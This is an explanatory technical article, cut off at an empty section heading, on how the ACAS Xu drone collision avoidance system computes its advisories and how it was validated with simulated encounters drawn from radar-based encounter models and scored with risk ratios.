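# How the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft was validated in simulation

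## What ACAS Xu does and what had to be shown about it

ACAS Xu is an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) for large uncrewed aircraft; the "u" stands for "unmanned". Once a second, it estimates the positions and velocities of nearby aircraft and looks up a score for each available maneuver in a table that engineers computed in advance. If there is a risk of collision, it instructs the remote pilot, or the aircraft's own controls, to climb, descend or turn. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the specification in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275. Much of the evidence for its safety comes from simulated close encounters, which a computer generates at random from statistical models of real traffic.

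### The last layer

Several layers of protection keep aircraft apart. The first is airspace design, which, for example, puts eastbound aircraft at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Air traffic controllers then order changes of altitude or heading, normally keeping aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as Kuchar and Drumm explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). Where no controller separates aircraft, pilots keep clear of one another by sight. Collision avoidance is for the final minute or so before a possible collision, after these other layers have failed.

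Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder. An encounter is the stretch of flight, roughly a minute long, in which the two come close. A resolution advisory is the instruction that a system issues to prevent a collision. As a stand-in for collisions, researchers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. This lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Stanford and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, cites an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

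American flight rules require pilots to watch for other traffic and avoid it, but an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do this. The introduction to EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) lists the workarounds drone operators have used: waivers, chase planes, ground observers, and airspace closed to everyone else. None of these suits routine flight among other traffic. The alternative is a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors and software in place of the pilot's eyesight.

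Detect and avoid has two jobs: remaining well clear, which means adjusting the flight path early enough that a conflict never becomes a hazard, and collision avoidance, which is the last resort. A loss of well clear is a breach of the larger separation volume around the aircraft. It is much less serious than an NMAC and usually precedes one. The exact boundary depends on the traffic. *TSO-C212a* (2025), a US Federal Aviation Administration order on airborne radars, gives a general en route definition and a separate one for non-cooperative intruders, which are aircraft such as gliders that carry no working transponder (the radio device that answers interrogations with identity and altitude).

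### TCAS II and its rules

Airliners have carried a collision avoidance system since the 1990s. TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) interrogates nearby transponders, gets the range from the round-trip time of the signal and reads the altitude from the reply. It then projects both flight paths in straight lines. If the projected paths pass too close too soon, it issues a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision. This advisory only draws the pilot's attention to the threat. If the threat persists, the system issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

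TCAS chooses the advisory by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent. Each projection assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation, then the gentlest maneuver in that direction that still gives enough. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute can clear the intruder by 400 feet if it slows its descent to 500 feet per minute. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend"; if it were 200 feet higher, the advisory would be "climb".

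The full logic takes up 744 pages, according to Stroeve in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, because designers kept adding rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and multiple intruders. A Lincoln Laboratory report, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), says that the justification for some of these rules has been lost. The rules are also slow to change. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes and took nearly six years, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013). Straight-line projection also works poorly when a pilot does something unexpected, a weakness that contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany.

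Operators also could not simply install TCAS II on a drone. It cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, and its bearing estimates are too rough to steer by. A remote pilot reacts late because of the radio link, and may fail to notice that an intruder is reporting a false altitude or maneuvering the wrong way. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of TCAS on the US Air Force's Global Hawk in which risk rose sharply once the response took longer than 10 to 15 seconds. With very long delays, the aircraft could be at greater risk with TCAS than without it.

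### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X, the family to which Xu belongs, replaces most of the handwritten rules with the solution to an optimization problem. Its designers specify how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out when to alert. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method, which uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The model needs the possible states, the available actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a penalty for each outcome.

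For vertical advisories, a state consists of the altitude difference between the aircraft, their vertical rates, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The actions are the available advisories, including none. In the probability model, the intruder's acceleration is random, with a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, and the pilot's response delay is also random. An NMAC carries a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening, or reversing an advisory carries a small one. Holland and colleagues also describe a small reward for ending an alert, so that alerts do not last longer than they should.

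Dynamic programming then solves the problem backward from the moment of potential collision. For a state s and an action a, the expected total cost is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, P the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. The sum runs over all next states. An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let a collision cost 1,000 and an advisory 10, and put the ownship slightly below the intruder one step before they meet. With no advisory it has a 25% chance of drifting into the collision state, for an expected cost of 250. If a descent cuts that chance to 5%, the cost is 10 + 50 = 60. If a climb raises it to 50%, the cost is 510. All three numbers go into the table, and 60, the best of them, becomes the value of that state when the computation moves one step further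 back in time.

Repeating this for every state and every step accounts for all possible trajectories without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues say there are more of these trajectories than particles in the universe. The prototype needed up to 10 million states. A desktop computer filled its table in about ten minutes, and the table took up about 300 megabytes.

Some of the resulting behavior surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart, the best action is often to wait, which TCAS does not do. The intruder may still end up above or below, and an early advisory might send the aircraft the wrong way and have to be reversed.

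In flight, the exact state is unknown, so the tracking software supplies a set of possible states, each with a weight b(s) for how probable it is. For every action, the system averages the stored costs over these states, Σ b(s) × Q(s, a), interpolating where a state falls between the table's grid points. It then chooses the action with the lowest average cost. This is an approximation, because the stored costs are calculated as if the state will be known exactly from the next step onward. But it is fast and accounts for uncertainty, whereas TCAS works from a single best guess.

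Just before choosing an action, the software adds further penalties for things the table leaves out, such as a descent close to the ground. Coordination also works through penalties. If both aircraft carry a system, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's software then puts a prohibitive penalty on climbing. With several intruders, the system finds each action's worst expected result across all of them and takes the action whose worst result is least bad.

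"Optimal" here means optimal for the chosen model and costs. If real intruders maneuver more violently than the model allows, the optimization will not reveal it. The costs are also set by judgment. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months for the airliner version, with simulations after each round to find what to fix next. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, warns that a design tuned this way can inherit the simulations' biases, and that approval should therefore rest on sufficiently independent tests.

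### What is different about Xu

Large drones often climb poorly, so Xu can also tell them to turn. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* describes Xu's advisories as vertical, horizontal or "blended", meaning both at once. The horizontal logic has its own table, in which each state consists of the intruder's range and bearing, the relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

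A single table for both dimensions would have been better in principle, but ACAS Xu's designers judged the problem too large to solve. As a rough illustration, with ten grid points per variable, the five vertical variables give 100,000 states and the seven horizontal ones give 10 million, but a joint problem with nine variables would have a billion. Each table therefore reduces the other dimension to one number, the time remaining. As Stroeve points out, this means the combined advice is not optimal in three dimensions, even under the model's own assumptions.

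Turning also complicates coordination. In a vertical maneuver, one aircraft climbs and the other descends. When two aircraft meet head-on, both should turn the same way, say to the right, but an aircraft overtaking another should turn away from it. The correct choice is less obvious when paths cross. Xu uses a separate table, computed by the same method, to select the message it sends to the other aircraft.

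Xu can use an air-to-air radar to detect intruders without transponders. Unlike TCAS II, it also gives guidance for remaining well clear. To produce this guidance, it uses the collision avoidance tables to estimate how much a given course would raise the risk. The method, called rollout, improves on a starting rule of thumb but does not guarantee the best answer.

ACAS Xu is a large system to validate. Stroeve counts 582 algorithms and 5 gigabytes of tables in it, against 362 algorithms and 80 megabytes in the airliner version. (Researchers have compressed such tables into neural networks, which raise separate questions.) The published standard contains the algorithms, written in the programming language Julia, and RTCA distributes the tables. The standard omits the decision model and the costs that produced the tables. An outside evaluator can therefore run the finished system but cannot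 use the standard alone to recompute the tables or check why a given number in them has the value it does.

The standard covers en route flight and does not include requirements for operations near airports. By default, Xu issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. An appendix offers manufacturers optional changes, including a different altitude cutoff and adjustable alert sensitivity. EUROCAE states that the validation did not include these changes and that anyone who uses them must make their own safety case.

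### The family and its approval

ACAS Xu is one of several related systems. ACAS Xa is the successor to TCAS II on airliners and issues the same vertical advisories. An associated mode, Xo, handles special procedures such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS sXu is for small drones and ACAS Xr is for rotorcraft. RTCA (2024) recorded the sXu standard and a revision of Xa as complete, and added a revision of the Xu standard to its committee's tasks. The Xr standard was still a draft in March 2026, when EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on it.

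A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE writes these standards by consensus among regulators, manufacturers, laboratories, pilots' unions and other interested parties. According to minutes from RTCA (2020), reviewers submitted nearly 900 comments on the Xu draft, about a hundred of them high priority, and no reviewer withheld agreement. On 9 September 2020 the committee heard the final simulation results from Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, then approved the text without objection. A Johns Hopkins engineer proposed the motion, and an FAA official, whom Katz and colleagues credit with funding all four variants, seconded it. The meeting was a technical review by people who knew the system well, many of whom had helped to build it.

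Xu also had to meet the general American standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, which sets performance requirements without prescribing an algorithm. Xu's alert timing departed from those requirements in seven areas. The two committees involved agreed on exemptions and documented them in an appendix to DO-365.

Before equipment built to a standard can fly, the FAA, or its European counterpart EASA, issues an order that tells manufacturers how to build compliant equipment, and then approves its installation on each type of aircraft. Pilots and controllers also need procedures, above all the rule that a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. The FAA's recent orders on detect-and-avoid equipment and radar include a radar class designed to support Xu, as Unmanned Airspace reports in *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*.

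### Why test flights cannot settle the matter

To win approval, the developers had to show that Xu prevents NMACs and seldom causes new ones, that it works alongside TCAS II, and that it does not alert so often that pilots stop trusting it. Demonstrating safety through flight alone would take far too long. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports collide about once in 650 million flight hours and that they fly more than 75 million hours a year worldwide. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take nearly two billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of flying by every jet transport in the world, and there is no comparably large fleet of large drones. Even a record with no collisions would not show how much of the safety was due to the collision avoidance system rather than to controllers and the airspace, because nobody can fly the same encounter both with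 and without the system.

A simulator can do that, and the ratio of the two NMAC probabilities, called the risk ratio, is the central number in the safety case. The ratio is only as reliable as the simulated encounters and pilots, so developers and outside researchers have also gathered other evidence. They replay radar recordings of real encounters to see how often the system would alert in ordinary traffic. They test it on deliberately difficult encounters and use search algorithms to look for the most likely ways it could fail. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that parts of the ACAS X logic are safe under stated assumptions. Other researchers add sensor errors and pilots who follow advisories less reliably to the simulations. Real pilots respond to the advisories in simulators, and test aircraft fly scripted encounters. Once a system is in service, it automatically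 broadcasts each resolution advisory, and analysts on the ground can use these broadcasts to study what it did.

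## Radar records and the encounter models built from them

Recorded near mid-air collisions are too rare to provide a large test on their own, so engineers use encounter models to generate artificial encounters. An encounter model is a set of probability tables that engineers fill by counting what aircraft did in radar recordings. A computer can draw as many encounters from the tables as a study needs. Each encounter specifies the starting positions of two aircraft and the turns, climbs and descents they would make without a collision avoidance system. The models include general features such as altitude and airspace class, but not specific airways or airports.

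### From twelve radars to a national feed

MITRE, an American research organization, developed the first encounter model in the 1980s to support the US requirement that large airliners carry TCAS. A chart in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) lists 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites for this model. It covered only vertical motion, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, later added horizontal motion. Eurocontrol's model used 2,387 encounters from six radars.

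These later models allowed each aircraft one maneuver in each dimension. For example, an aircraft could go from level flight into a descent, but could not then start to climb. Real tracks often show several changes of course or vertical rate within a single encounter. Such intruders are hard for a collision avoidance system to handle because its tracking software needs time to detect each change. The models therefore left out some of the most demanding cases.

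In 2006 the FAA and the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security asked Lincoln Laboratory for new encounter models. The data came from an Air Force squadron in Utah that receives a continuous feed from civil and military radars across the country. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues built a model from nine months of this feed, from December 2007 to August 2008, and describe the process in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008). The recordings cover about 24 million flight hours. In 21.2 million of these, the aircraft transmitted an individual transponder code assigned by a controller. In the other 2.9 million, it transmitted 1200, the code that American pilots set when they fly by sight and receive no controller services.

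### Finding the encounters

Software first joined the radar reports into tracks and merged tracks of the same aircraft from different radars. It then searched for pairs of aircraft that came close. A coarse filter kept pairs within 2.5 nautical miles of each other that would meet within 51 seconds at their current closing speed. A finer test imitated the way TCAS decides that an intruder is a threat. With r for the horizontal distance and c for the speed at which it shrinks, the horizontal half of the test is

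r ≤ D or (r − D) / c ≤ T

A pair of aircraft passes the vertical half if their altitude difference is below a limit Z or will reach zero within T seconds, and the pair has to pass both halves at the same moment. Near the ground, D is 0.35 nautical miles, T is 20 seconds and Z is 750 feet. Above 29,500 feet, they are 1.5 nautical miles, 40 seconds and 850 feet. For example, two low-flying aircraft that are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots are 19.8 seconds from reaching D, so they just pass the horizontal half.

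The test is deliberately looser than the real TCAS logic because a new system might alert where TCAS would not, and that alert might create a danger. The model therefore needs harmless encounters as well as dangerous ones.

The coarse filter found 5,156,995 candidates, and the finer test and data-quality checks cut them to 943,386. Removing pairs in which both aircraft transmitted transponder code 1200, which belong in a different model, left 599,794. The team then removed 125,003 cases of formation flight, 51,984 encounters in special-use airspace and 10,940 approaches to parallel runways, leaving 411,867 encounters. In most of the cases removed in this last step, the pilots were presumably close to each other on purpose.

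To check the filter, the team used a radar at Lincoln Laboratory that also receives the messages TCAS units send when they issue an advisory. Over 52 days it recorded 23 advisories with usable positions for both aircraft, and the filter caught 20 of them. Of the three it missed, one occurred at the edge of radar coverage, another involved aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, and in the third an aircraft had switched off its transponder to join a formation. The sample is small, but none of the misses suggests a serious flaw.

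Other publications give different totals for the same nine months. The chart of earlier and later models has 427,367 encounters, while *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) gives 393,077. The correlated-model report is itself inconsistent. Its tables for bearing and airspace class each add up to 411,867, but the altitude table in its worked example adds up to 427,367, the same as the chart. Most likely, the chart and the altitude table date from an earlier round of processing, before a stricter filter removed another 15,500 encounters. Two thirds of the difference lies below 3,000 feet, so the filter may have concerned traffic near airports. The count of 393,077 may reflect a further round, but this is a guess. The highest and lowest totals differ by about 8%, which matters little for the shape of the encounters but directly affects any estimate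 of how often they happen.

### From tracks to tables

Radar tracks are noisy. The software deleted points that implied a ground speed above 800 knots, a turn faster than 10 degrees per second or a vertical rate above 5,000 feet per minute. It then replaced each remaining position with a weighted average of its neighbors in time:

yᵢ = Σ w(tᵢ, tⱼ) xⱼ / Σ w(tᵢ, tⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the raw position at time tⱼ, and both sums run over j. The weight w follows a bell curve, so positions closest in time count most. Its standard deviation is 5 seconds for horizontal positions and 15 seconds for altitude, which needs more smoothing because many transponders report it only in steps of 100 feet. The smoothing also blunts short, sharp climbs and descents. Finally, the software filled in a position for every second, since the radars detect an aircraft only every 5 to 12 seconds.

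The team extracted sixteen variables from each pair of tracks. Some describe the setting, such as the altitude layer and the airspace class. Others describe the moment of closest approach, when the horizontal distance between the aircraft is smallest. These are the horizontal and vertical miss distances, the angle between the two headings, and whether the second aircraft is ahead of or behind the first. The rest are each aircraft's type of transponder code, airspeed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. "Aircraft 1" is the higher aircraft at closest approach.

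The team then sorted every value into bins. Vertical rate has nine bins, with boundaries at 400, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 feet per minute for both climb and descent, and airspeed has six, most of them 100 knots wide. This let the team calculate probabilities by counting, because a bin's probability is its share of the recorded cases.

The software adds 1 to each count, so that an event missing from the nine months of data is very unlikely in the model instead of impossible. This has a small effect on every draw.

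### Two networks

The sixteen variables and their bins allow about 450 billion combinations, but the data contain only about 400,000 encounters, so a table counting how often each combination occurs would be almost entirely empty. Treating the variables as independent would be simple but inaccurate. For example, it would produce aircraft that climb steeply and turn hard at the same time, which real aircraft seldom do.

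A Bayesian network is a compromise between the two. It is a diagram with arrows from some variables to others, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on the variables whose arrows point to it. The table for horizontal miss distance, for instance, lists probabilities for each combination of altitude layer, vertical miss distance and the two airspeeds, and leaves out the other eleven variables.

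In earlier models, engineers had largely used their judgment to decide which variables to link. Lincoln Laboratory had a search program choose the links, using a score that reflects how likely a given network would be to produce the recorded data. A network with too few links misses real relationships, while one with too many spreads the data over so many table entries that each rests on a handful of cases. A simpler model in the same family needs 16 parameters with no links and 7,651,840 with every possible link, while its best-scoring network needs 9,296. The program could not try every network, so it added and removed links step by step. The team also limited each variable to five incoming links and fixed a rough order, from airspace to aircraft type to motion to miss distance. The search may therefore have missed the best possible network.

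The model has two networks, one of which sets up the encounter. The table below lists that network's variables in an order in which a computer can sample them, with an example.

| Variable | Bins | Depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of aircraft 2 at closest approach | 2 | – | ahead |
| Altitude layer | 5 | – | 10,000 to 18,000 ft |
| Airspace class | 4 | altitude layer | "other" |
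| Code type, aircraft 1 | 2 | altitude layer, airspace class | assigned |
| Vertical rate, aircraft 1 | 9 | altitude layer, own code type | level |
| Code type, aircraft 2 | 2 | altitude layer, airspace class, code type of aircraft 1 | 1200 |
| Vertical rate, aircraft 2 | 9 | altitude layer, own code type, vertical rate of aircraft 1 | climbing at 600 ft/min |
| Vertical miss distance | 10 | altitude layer, both vertical rates | 350 ft |
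| Airspeed, aircraft 2 | 6 | altitude layer, own code type and vertical rate | 160 knots |
| Airspeed, aircraft 1 | 6 | altitude layer, own code type and vertical rate, airspeed of aircraft 2 | 260 knots |
| Horizontal miss distance | 4 | altitude layer, vertical miss distance, both airspeeds | 0.3 nautical miles |
| Acceleration, aircraft 1 | 5 | altitude layer, own airspeed and vertical rate | none |
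| Turn rate, aircraft 1 | 9 | own code type, airspeed and acceleration | none |
| Acceleration, aircraft 2 | 5 | altitude layer, own airspeed and vertical rate, acceleration of aircraft 1 | none |
| Turn rate, aircraft 2 | 9 | own code type, airspeed and acceleration, turn rate of aircraft 1 | none |
| Angle between headings | 12 | both airspeeds | 130 degrees |

The other network moves the encounter forward one second at a time, changing only the vertical rates and turn rates. An aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its current vertical rate and the altitude layer. Its next turn rate depends on its current turn rate, the altitude layer and the new vertical rate. This makes the model a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state.

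This second network has no arrows between the two aircraft. They are related through the encounter's setup, but neither reacts to the other once the encounter is running. If a pilot in the recordings saw the other aircraft and turned away, the turn is in the data, but the model treats it as an ordinary turn.

### Drawing one encounter

The first draw in the example places the second aircraft ahead in 50.1% of cases and behind in 49.9%. The altitude layer from 10,000 to 18,000 feet has a probability of about 7%, since most recorded encounters took place at lower altitudes. In that layer, the airspace class is "other" in 97% of cases. The recordings contain no encounter in this layer in class D airspace, which surrounds smaller airports with a control tower, but the 1 added to its count still gives class D a probability of 1 in 28,208.

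The draws continue down the table. The values below airspace class are invented, but each falls within a real bin. Once the computer has chosen a bin, it picks a random value within it, so the bin from 400 to 1,000 feet per minute might give a climb rate of 600. If the bin contains zero, the computer uses exactly zero, because otherwise few simulated aircraft would fly straight and level.

The second network then updates the encounter one second at a time. In this altitude layer, the data contain 946,680 one-second steps that began with aircraft 1 flying level. It was still level a second later in 943,084 of them (99.6%), and the rest divide almost evenly between starting to climb and starting to descend. Over the 49 steps of an encounter, this gives the aircraft about a one in six chance of leaving level flight. Even when the bin does not change, the computer may pick a new value within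 it, with a probability of about 5% per second for vertical rates and 8% for turn rates.

The program then shifts and rotates the two separate flight paths until they meet the listed conditions for closest approach, which comes 40 seconds after the start. In the example, aircraft 1 flies north at 260 knots and aircraft 2 flies southeast at 160 knots, so they approach each other at 383 knots. At closest approach, the line between the two aircraft is at right angles to their relative motion. Only two positions for aircraft 2 at a distance of 0.3 nautical miles meet this condition. The draw of "ahead" selects the one about 0.1 nautical miles in front of aircraft 1 and 0.28 nautical miles to its right.

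The program can now work backward to the starting positions by assuming that neither aircraft changes what it is doing. Aircraft 2 must start about 4 nautical miles ahead of aircraft 1, 1 nautical mile to its left and 750 feet below. It climbs as it crosses in front of aircraft 1 and passes 350 feet below it. This encounter would not be a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In the American model, about 3 encounters in 1,000 end in an NMAC when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system. Safety studies therefore draw the dangerous encounters more often and correct for this afterward.

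Some aircraft flying nearly side by side are already very close 40 seconds before closest approach. A real system would have acted earlier, so for these encounters the program extends both paths backward in time until the aircraft are far enough apart.

### How closely the model matches real traffic

Kochenderfer's team checked the correlated model on features it does not contain as variables. The two aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of encounters in the radar data and in 11.42% of 10,000 encounters drawn from the model. They closed very slowly in 0.34% of encounters in the data and 0.56% in the model. Both differences are small in absolute terms, but larger than chance would explain in a sample of that size. The extra slow closures probably make the simulation a slightly harder test, because they are difficult for TCAS.

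The team also found that the probabilities had almost stopped changing as more data was added. Nine months of data was therefore enough to fill the tables, but this check could not detect an error in the assumptions behind them.

Espindle and colleagues made a stronger check using data from outside the model: 10,702 tracks from real encounters in which a TCAS unit had issued an advisory. Below 18,000 feet, 60 to 70% of these aircraft were in level flight, compared with 60 to 75% in encounters drawn from the model. The advisories all came from busy areas around airports and very few occurred at high altitude, so the comparison is less informative at those altitudes.

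The European model differs much more. Only 35 to 55% of its aircraft fly level, partly because its radars, in southern England and France, recorded more traffic near airports. Intruders that climb or descend are harder for TCAS to track, which is one reason TCAS achieves a better risk ratio on American encounters. Encounters are also more frequent in the American data, at one per 61 flight hours compared with one per 431 in the European data. Espindle and colleagues attribute most of this difference to denser traffic, and estimate the American density at about three times the European. That would leave a factor of about two for other causes, such as more Americans flying by sight.

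Even the American rate depends on which hours and airspace are counted. Dividing by all flight hours gives one per 61 hours. Kochenderfer and colleagues counted only the hours of aircraft with assigned codes, left out special-use airspace, and got one per 48. An estimate of NMACs per flight hour depends on which of these figures is used, but a risk ratio does not.

The recordings also contain some avoidance maneuvers. Some aircraft were probably obeying TCAS advisories, and others were avoiding traffic that their pilots had seen. The team could not tell from the radar data which aircraft carried TCAS, so it could not remove these maneuvers. It expected no significant bias, because American pilots responded to relatively few advisories. Any bias would tend to make the aircraft miss each other by more than they would have without these maneuvers.

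### Aircraft that controllers do not separate

The correlated model described so far samples both aircraft together. It applies when both have transponders and at least one is in contact with a controller. The controller has probably noticed the conflict and spoken to at least one pilot, so the two aircraft's movements are related. The modelers needed recordings of pairs of aircraft to learn that relationship.

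If both aircraft transmit code 1200, or one has no transponder, a controller is unlikely to have intervened. The uncorrelated model assumes that such aircraft meet by chance, so it generates each flight path separately, and another program then brings the two together. The model therefore needs recordings of ordinary flights rather than encounters. Two weeks of traffic, about 74,000 flight hours, were enough for the version Lincoln Laboratory described in 2008. *Preliminary Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Kuchar and colleagues, 2008) lists six variables: airspace class, altitude layer, airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. Unlike the correlated model, the uncorrelated model allows acceleration to change every second.

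The resulting flights can include repeated maneuvers. In one published example, one aircraft turns left and climbs from 2,100 to 2,900 feet while the other descends through a 270-degree right turn, and they pass about 100 feet apart vertically and 460 feet horizontally. The older models could not produce repeated maneuvers because they allowed only one per dimension.

Engineers need both models to simulate encounters for a large drone on a flight plan. They use the correlated model when the other aircraft is an airliner or a light aircraft with a working transponder, and the uncorrelated model when it has no transponder, in which case ACAS Xu can use radar.

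The uncorrelated model has a gap in its data on aircraft without transponders. Radar detects these aircraft only as echoes, usually without altitude, and often loses them among other echoes. The team therefore used aircraft transmitting code 1200 as stand-ins, reasoning that they too are mostly small, fly low and maneuver often. A later report, *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0*, compared these tracks with radar echoes from aircraft without transponders and concluded that the tracks represent conventional aircraft of that kind well. Because such echoes normally lack altitude, the comparison can have provided little evidence about climbs and descents.

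### Gliders, oceans and airports

The stand-ins do not work for gliders and balloons, which fly quite differently and rarely carry transponders. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) cites an FAA survey in which more than 85% of gliders and 95% of balloons and airships had no transponder. The team collected more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks for these kinds of aircraft, many of which pilots had uploaded to websites for competitions or for fun. It built nine models, for gliders, paragliders, two kinds of hang glider, powered paragliders, hot air balloons, weather balloons, airships and skydivers.

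Competition pilots may fly differently from other glider pilots, although the speeds in the data matched what gliders can do. Because pilots upload their flights voluntarily, the data also don't show how many gliders are flying in a given place. Researchers can therefore use the models to test how well a system avoids gliders, but not to estimate how often it will need to avoid one.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Technical Documentation* lists the models that followed. A second version of the uncorrelated model appeared in 2013 and replaced an interim model for coastal areas. A second version of the correlated model appeared in 2018. The newer versions used data from a radar network that had grown to more than 200 sites.

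The due regard model, from 2013, covers flight over the oceans, where military and other state aircraft may fly without following civil air traffic procedures if they fly with "due regard" for the safety of others. Its data cover more than 10,000 flight hours over the Atlantic and Pacific and came from the FAA's traffic management feed, which Lincoln Laboratory had decided not to use for its 2008 models. The feed includes only aircraft on instrument flight plans and gives one position per minute, so it provides little information about quick maneuvers or about aircraft that file no such plan.

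Encounters near airports need a separate model because landing aircraft follow each other along fixed paths. Lincoln Laboratory built one to support the general detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365. One part samples the positions of the two aircraft at closest approach, and another samples the flight paths that lead there. The model covers encounters between a drone on a straight approach to a smaller airport and an aircraft landing or taking off. Because ACAS Xu's own standard has no requirements for operations near airports, this model matters more for detect and avoid in general than for Xu.

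The models also had a gap at low altitude, since the 2008 correlated model starts at 1,000 feet above the ground and the uncorrelated one at 500 feet. For newer low-altitude models, Lincoln Laboratory used aircraft's broadcasts of their own positions, recorded by a network of volunteers. These recordings cannot include aircraft that don't broadcast, and in 2021 Underhill and Weinert, who had both worked on the models, published a paper on which models can serve as stand-ins at low altitude. A separate model of air ambulance helicopters uses 758 flight hours from a single operator in Massachusetts, and Lincoln Laboratory has not validated it for other helicopters.

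The probability tables for many of these models are public, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory also distributes software and sets of ready-made encounters. Outside researchers can therefore test a system on the same kinds of encounters as its developers do.

### Crewed aircraft in place of drones

For ACAS Xu, the greatest weakness of the 2008 models is that the radar data contained few drones, if any. In the correlated-model report, Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that they expect the model to suit a drone if controllers treat the drone exactly like a crewed aircraft and its pilot responds in the same way, but that the model otherwise needs adjusting. Drones also turn and climb at different rates from crewed aircraft, and the data cannot be used to estimate how often they will meet other traffic.

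An engineer can partly correct for this by giving one aircraft the flight path of a drone and drawing only the other from the model. The speeds of the two aircraft are related, so just overwriting the drone's speed would break the links between variables. The straightforward solution is to draw complete encounters and keep only those in which the first aircraft matches the drone. This preserves the links, but the number of rejected draws can grow exponentially with the number of variables that have to match. The engineer can instead overwrite the values and weight each encounter to correct for the change, or redraw the arrows of the network so that the drone's variables come first.

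Lincoln Laboratory chose to redraw the arrows for a model of the Air Force's Global Hawk, but it still needed to know how the aircraft flies. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they had no statistically meaningful set of Global Hawk flight data. They proposed a hypothetical model that would combine flight tests, performance figures and expected flight profiles.

These methods can correct for the drone's speed and climb rate, but not for how controllers and other pilots behave when one of the aircraft is a drone, which the recordings don't show. This is a more serious problem for the correlated model, whose encounters reflect how controllers handled crewed aircraft. The uncorrelated model assumes that neither aircraft has reacted to the other, so an engineer can replace one with a drone and leave the other unchanged. That assumption may be wrong in a particular case, but it is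 no worse for a drone than for a crewed aircraft.

For small drones, researchers found substitutes for radar data. One Lincoln Laboratory model uses public maps to generate flights along infrastructure and other places that a commercial drone might inspect, so it reflects where operators are likely to send drones rather than a statistical record of where they went. Another, built with Stanford University, uses flight logs that hobbyists uploaded to DroneShare, a website that held data from more than 75,000 flights before it closed. For air taxis, which barely existed when the work began, a program randomly chooses features of a takeoff or landing and then calculates a flight path that fits them.

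MIT Lincoln Laboratory also publishes a table showing which model to use for each pairing of aircraft. The table lists the pairing of a small commercial drone with an aircraft under air traffic control as unknown or still in development, along with every pairing that involves an air taxi. It has no entries for encounters between two drones.

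## From simulated encounters to a risk ratio

One simulated encounter is weak evidence about a collision avoidance system, because most encounters end harmlessly even if nobody reacts. Developers therefore run a large set of encounters twice, once with the system off and once with it on, and compare how often the two aircraft have a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The result is the risk ratio:

RR = P(NMAC | encounter, with the system) / P(NMAC | encounter, without it)

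If the ratio is 0.1, the system removes 90% of the risk. If it is above 1, the aircraft would be safer without the system.

The method predates ACAS X. Engineers have used encounter models to certify TCAS since the early 1980s. Most of the numbers below come from a 2009 study by Espindle and colleagues, who tested an upgrade of TCAS II from version 7.0 to 7.1. Lincoln Laboratory developed a simulator for the upgrade and later released an open-source version. In *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022) used the open-source version to test detect-and-avoid equipment for drones.

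### Prevented, unresolved and induced

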